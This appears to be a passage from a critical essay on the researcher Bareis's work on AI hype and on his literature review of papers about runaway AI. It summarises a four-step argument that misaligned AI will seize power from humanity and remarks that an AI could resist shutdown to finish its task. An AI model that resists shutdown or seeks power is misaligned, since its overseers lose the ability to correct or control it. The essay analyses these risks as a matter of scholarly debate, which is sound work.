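2. Journalists and users dwelt on its uncanny side, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged the reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife.
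3. The press presented the competition between technology companies as a battle.
4. Well-known figures spoke of salvation or extinction, and Bareis counts the warnings as hype too.

His most surprising finding, in the third part, is that the newspaper used the language of battle more than the companies' chief executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes worried him. This is hard to reconcile with *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, in which Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis (2025) insist that hype is "never accidental". Executives may start a hype on purpose, but reporters looking for a good headline can enlarge it without any shared plan.

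Public statements alone also cannot show which of the 17 people on Bareis's list spoke from opportunism and which from conviction. The list includes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance faster, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed a call to pause it. Bareis did not compare the 17 with equally prominent people who spoke soberly, and he concedes that he left out investment and stock-market data.

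The essay with Belsunces Gonçalves has better evidence of intent. Start-up manuals encourage founders to overstate their technology, and the two add that many investors ask for the most ambitious story possible. They recall the internet boom, when yearly venture capital investment rose from $1.5 billion in 1994 to $90 billion in 2000, before the Nasdaq index lost 78% of its value. Their remedy, hype literacy, includes asking who gains from a promised future and whom it leaves out. In April 2026, Bareis and colleagues turned the idea into a free online course for journalists, students and anyone else interested, announced in Human-IST's *Hype Literacy Toolkit* (2026). He and Belsunces Gonçalves also work with the online magazine Tech Policy Press on *The Hype Studies Series*, which was still adding articles in August 2026.

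All this publicity conflicts with Bareis's advice in the ChatGPT article that the best way to defeat hypers is to ignore them, because even criticism gives them the attention they want. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, that his group is still trying to work out how to escape this problem.

### When a bold promise comes true

In May 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, rather than around 2050 as people had previously thought. Scientists and campaign groups accused her of hyping AI, and Bareis cites her remark as a sign that the chatbot hype had reached policy. If a prediction as bold as hers came true on time, it would be unclear whether it had ever been hype.

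Whether hype can help explain a successful prediction depends on what was predicted. If a chief executive promises record revenue and the company achieves it, Bareis could attribute part of the success to hype, since excited customers buy more. He could not say the same if the executive had promised that a model would pass a difficult mathematics test, because hype can raise money for computers but cannot make a wrong answer correct.

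Successes of this kind would not show that AI will fulfil its other promises. A company can have high revenue without making a profit, and a high score in mathematics is little evidence that AI will reduce inequality or loneliness. When Hendrix asked how hype studies keeps up with real advances, Bareis replied that one must first ask what AI is meant to solve. That is a fair question, but it concerns the value of the advances, not whether the bold predictions of them were exaggerated.

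Bareis could also answer that hype concerns the strategic use of a promise, not its accuracy. An executive who announces powerful AI to raise money, without caring whether the announcement is true, would be hyping even if the AI arrived on time. Frankfurt's remark that a bullshitter may be right supports this.

The answer is coherent, but it conflicts with Bareis's definition, which requires the promise to be exaggerated and implausible. In a note to the same article, he places exaggeration at the core, disagreeing with the media scholar Peter Vasterman, who leaves it out of his own definition of media hype. Bareis could say that a promise is implausible if the evidence at the time was against it, even if it later comes true. But then he would have to weigh that evidence in each case, and the article advises critics against arguing with hypers about plausibility.

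If he drops accuracy altogether, the diagnosis depends on motive, which he can rarely establish from his sources, and it becomes less useful. Bareis told Hendrix that he dreams of a "hype observatory" to warn policymakers early about expectations with no basis in fact, and such a body would have to judge accuracy. An official deciding whether to prepare for large job losses needs to know how likely they are. If she learns that the executive who predicted them wanted to impress investors, she has reason to check the prediction, but she still doesn't know whether it is wrong.

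## His claims about AI's abilities and existential risk

Bareis mostly studies what other people say about AI, but his thesis also contains technical claims of his own, written in 2024. He argues that AI is many models for different tasks, not a single thing. Each performs expertly in its own domain, he says, but such systems "quickly fail if transferred into other realms". He therefore considers "general purpose AI" a misleading term. His main example is ChatGPT, which he says fails at the simplest arithmetic because its underlying large language model works with probabilities and so is not equipped for exact algebra.

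The arithmetic example comes from Colin Fraser, who had tried ChatGPT on counting tasks and a simple number game. Fraser concluded that generative AI does worse "the more criteria it has to satisfy". Bareis adds that giving models more data and computing power does not necessarily improve them. Past predictions also gave him reason for caution. In 1965 the computer scientist Herbert Simon promised that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

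### What has failed and what survives

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the proof. Fraser's rule no longer holds, because an argument of that length has to satisfy a vast number of exact criteria.

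Bareis was right that statistical prediction and exact calculation are different processes, but he mistakenly treated a weakness of language models as a limit on any system built around them. A language model can write a short program to do a sum, or propose a step in a proof and have a checker reject it if it is wrong.

The claim about single domains has also failed. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the OpenAI model a record 170 points on an index of mathematical ability and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. A model that ranks first in one field and close behind the leader in another is not a specialist in Bareis's sense.

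"General purpose" was a reasonable term even in 2024. The European Parliament's draft definition, which Bareis quotes, required only that a foundation model be "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model can meet that definition and still do some tasks badly. Bareis's own warning that flaws in foundation models spread to other firms' products depends on the models being this adaptable.

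METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-based tasks.

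Models do much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar gap when it tested models on its own work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% of the marks in October 2026. By November the best had reached 82%, but none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts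 and struggled to pick out the key findings.

Naam makes the strongest version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He criticizes the extrapolations more than METR's own measurements, but the difference is too large to treat a time horizon as the length of an ordinary working task.

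Bareis's claims about arithmetic and narrow expertise are therefore out of date, but he is still right to warn against inferring general competence from success in one kind of task, and to doubt that more data and computing power are enough by themselves. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and developers reward the successful ones. This method works best on problems whose answers a computer can check.

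### Eighty-one papers on AI out of control

Bareis took the same distrust of general claims into *AI going rogue?*, the literature review from the project on uncontrollable AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) wanted to know what makes a future with runaway AI seem plausible to the people who write about it. They asked three questions:

1. How do authors define AI and risk, and how do they connect AI with existential risk?
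2. How do they treat the timing, probability and plausibility of a loss of control?
3. Which material, institutional, economic and social conditions do they discuss?

They chose peer-reviewed work because they expected such journals to examine arguments closely. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI. They found 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after a closer reading. At least two of the three read each paper, using a shared coding sheet. They also published the *Full list of literature corpus* (2025), so other researchers can check the selection.

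Many of the 81 papers define AI by comparing it with people. Their authors treat progress as a contest that machines win by beating humans at games or passing difficult tests. Bareis and his colleagues object that a test score is weak evidence of general ability. A considerable share of the authors also link the danger to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. One author expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. According to the review, such authors tend to assume, without argument, that machines will become conscious. They also shift from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, without defining AGI clearly.

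This criticism of those papers is fair, but it matters less for the risk itself. A chess program beats people without feeling anything, and an AI system, conscious or not, could resist being switched off just because that would stop it from finishing its task.

On the second question, Bareis and his colleagues found that probability estimates were very common. Several papers cite a survey of experts who gave, on average, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, and one author put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5%. The review calls such figures "technologies of distance", because a precise number makes a guess look objective and its author look like an expert. Numbers can have this effect, but they also make authors easier to hold to account, because other people can compare a forecast of 5% with what happens, which they can't do with the word "speculative".

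On the third question, almost none of the authors discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, server farms, investment and politics. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that growth in AI will run into physical limits and falling research productivity. Another was Leggett, who compares uncontrolled AI with corporations that pursue a return on capital regardless of the consequences.

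Bareis and his colleagues coded every paper but give no counts for these patterns. They use words like "many" and "few", so a reader cannot tell whether "a considerable proportion" means 20 papers or 50.

### The checklist and one argument

The review turns its findings into a checklist for analysts, policymakers and academics. The philosopher Leonard Dung's 2024 paper on human disempowerment makes a good test, because it has a bold conclusion and a clear structure. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, perhaps through extinction. The argument has roughly four steps:

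1. By 2100 it will be possible to build AI that could disempower humanity.
2. Incentives and poor coordination mean that if people can build it, they will.
3. It is hard to give AI the goals its designers intend, and many groups may build powerful AI, so some of it will have the wrong goals.
4. Power is useful for almost any goal, so such AI will try to take it from people, and will succeed.

| What the checklist asks | Dung's argument |
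|---|---|
| Does the author infer progress from games and benchmarks, or equate machines with people? | Partly. It starts from the speed of recent advances and the level AI has already reached. |
| Does the danger depend on speculative traits such as consciousness? | No. In a related 2023 paper, Dung requires superiority in areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking, and some competence in many others. |
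| Does the author present the risk as something that can be calculated? | Partly. It sets a deadline and concludes that the event will happen. |
| Does the argument take account of economic, political and material conditions? | Partly. Incentives and failures of coordination are essential to it. |
| Does the author have an interest in drawing attention to AI? | No obvious one. Dung is an academic philosopher. |

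The checklist helps identify points to challenge, namely Dung's confidence and the step from recent progress to future ability. It also shows that politics and economics have a place in at least one of the arguments that the review treats as separate from them. But none of its questions covers whether it is hard to give AI the intended goals, and Dung's argument fails if this is easy.

If each of the four steps is 80% likely, given the steps before it, the chance that all of them hold is about 41%, so Dung's "will" is too strong. If each is only 50% likely, the chance is still about 6%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show that an argument can fall far short of proving its conclusion and still describe a risk that a government should take seriously.

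### From weak arguments to "wishful worries"

Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in these papers are "wishful worries" more than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize. They borrow the phrase from David Brock, who used it for "problems that it would be nice to have" compared with the real troubles of the present.

The review's verdict goes further than its evidence, because bad arguments for a conclusion do not make the conclusion false. For example, the review shows that many authors ignore the supply of chips, but not that a chip shortage would prevent a catastrophe. Bareis and his colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved. The University of Fribourg's Human-IST institute announced the review in *AI going rogue?* (2026) with the line "Let's ask science", but the review examined how authors argue,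 not how AI systems behave.

Their search also left out much of the research on how AI systems behave. Technical safety researchers often publish at conferences or as preprints, and many never mention extinction. A paper on why models learn the wrong goals could enter the sample only if it focused on existential risk. Experiments published after September 2024 were too late to be included. The three authors admit that the databases do not cover every scientific view, but the people they mention as missing are the critics of existential risk, who "seem to publish elsewhere". They say less about the missing technical work, which might have counted against their verdict.

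Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* tries to explain why an existential catastrophe is unlikely. It argues that a rogue superintelligence would have to overcome many physical limits, and that researchers would have several natural points at which to step in by working on more immediate problems. This is a stronger case against existential risk than a complaint about rhetoric because readers can test it. Its weakness is that it depends on somebody noticing the trouble in time and being willing to stop, even when a competitor might not.

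Recent evidence also counts against part of Thorstad's argument about slowing growth. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

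That is far from the growth Thorstad was disputing, which would continue until machines exceeded people by as much as people exceed mice. Limits may still appear. The evidence is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. The review's interest in who owns AI is useful here, because a company with a commercial stake in the answer decides how much of the evidence outsiders may see.

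Attention to ownership and politics does not always make existential risk less plausible, however. A catastrophe could build up over years as societies came to depend on a few companies' systems, institutions weakened and each failure made the next harder to contain. It would not have to begin with one machine seizing power. Leggett's paper, which the review praises for its attention to corporate power, has "the End of Humanity" in its title. Bareis and his colleagues share this concern about dependence and concentrated power, but they treat these as present problems that discussion of existential risk draws attention away from. The same problems could equally lead to an existential catastrophe.

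### Longtermism, Andreessen and the charge of distraction

The review is less reliable when it describes people's beliefs. It says that longtermism, a view in ethics about the importance of the far future, treats the lives of all possible future people as "more valuable than those currently living on Earth". Most longtermists give each future life the same weight as a present one, and they emphasize the far future because they think vastly more people could live then than now. The review's wording could refer to the combined value of future lives, but a reader could easily take it to mean that longtermists think a person alive today matters less.

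The review is more plainly wrong about the investor Marc Andreessen. It says that his and Peter Thiel's close ties to Vice President JD Vance helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. But Andreessen has campaigned against the idea of existential risk, and in a 2023 essay he called the belief that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Bareis and his colleagues seem to have lumped together people who want to slow AI down because they fear it and people who want to speed it up.

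Bareis and his co-authors argue that fear of extinction distracts from present harms. They are right that politicians have limited attention, but they do not measure whether warnings about extinction reduce the attention that other harms receive. One of their own examples counts against the argument, because it shows that people who fear extinction and people who fear the power of big technology firms can want similar laws. California's SB 1047, a bill that they describe as steeped in alarm about existential risk, would have required safety tests and made large AI developers legally liable for some harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year earlier, during the dispute over the EU's AI Act, Bareis had argued for binding duties on much the same companies.

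### The Delphi survey

The experts in the project's planned Delphi survey could have addressed the main gap in the review by judging how plausible a loss of control is. The project is over, but ITAS lists no survey results among its publications. It does list the review, a 2024 article and several talks, including one in Barcelona in September 2025 on whether people were "hyping up" AI beyond human control.

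A Delphi survey would also have been awkward for the team, because such surveys often ask experts for dates and probabilities, which, according to the review, make guesses seem authoritative. The team could have reduced this problem by publishing the reasons and disagreements behind each estimate.
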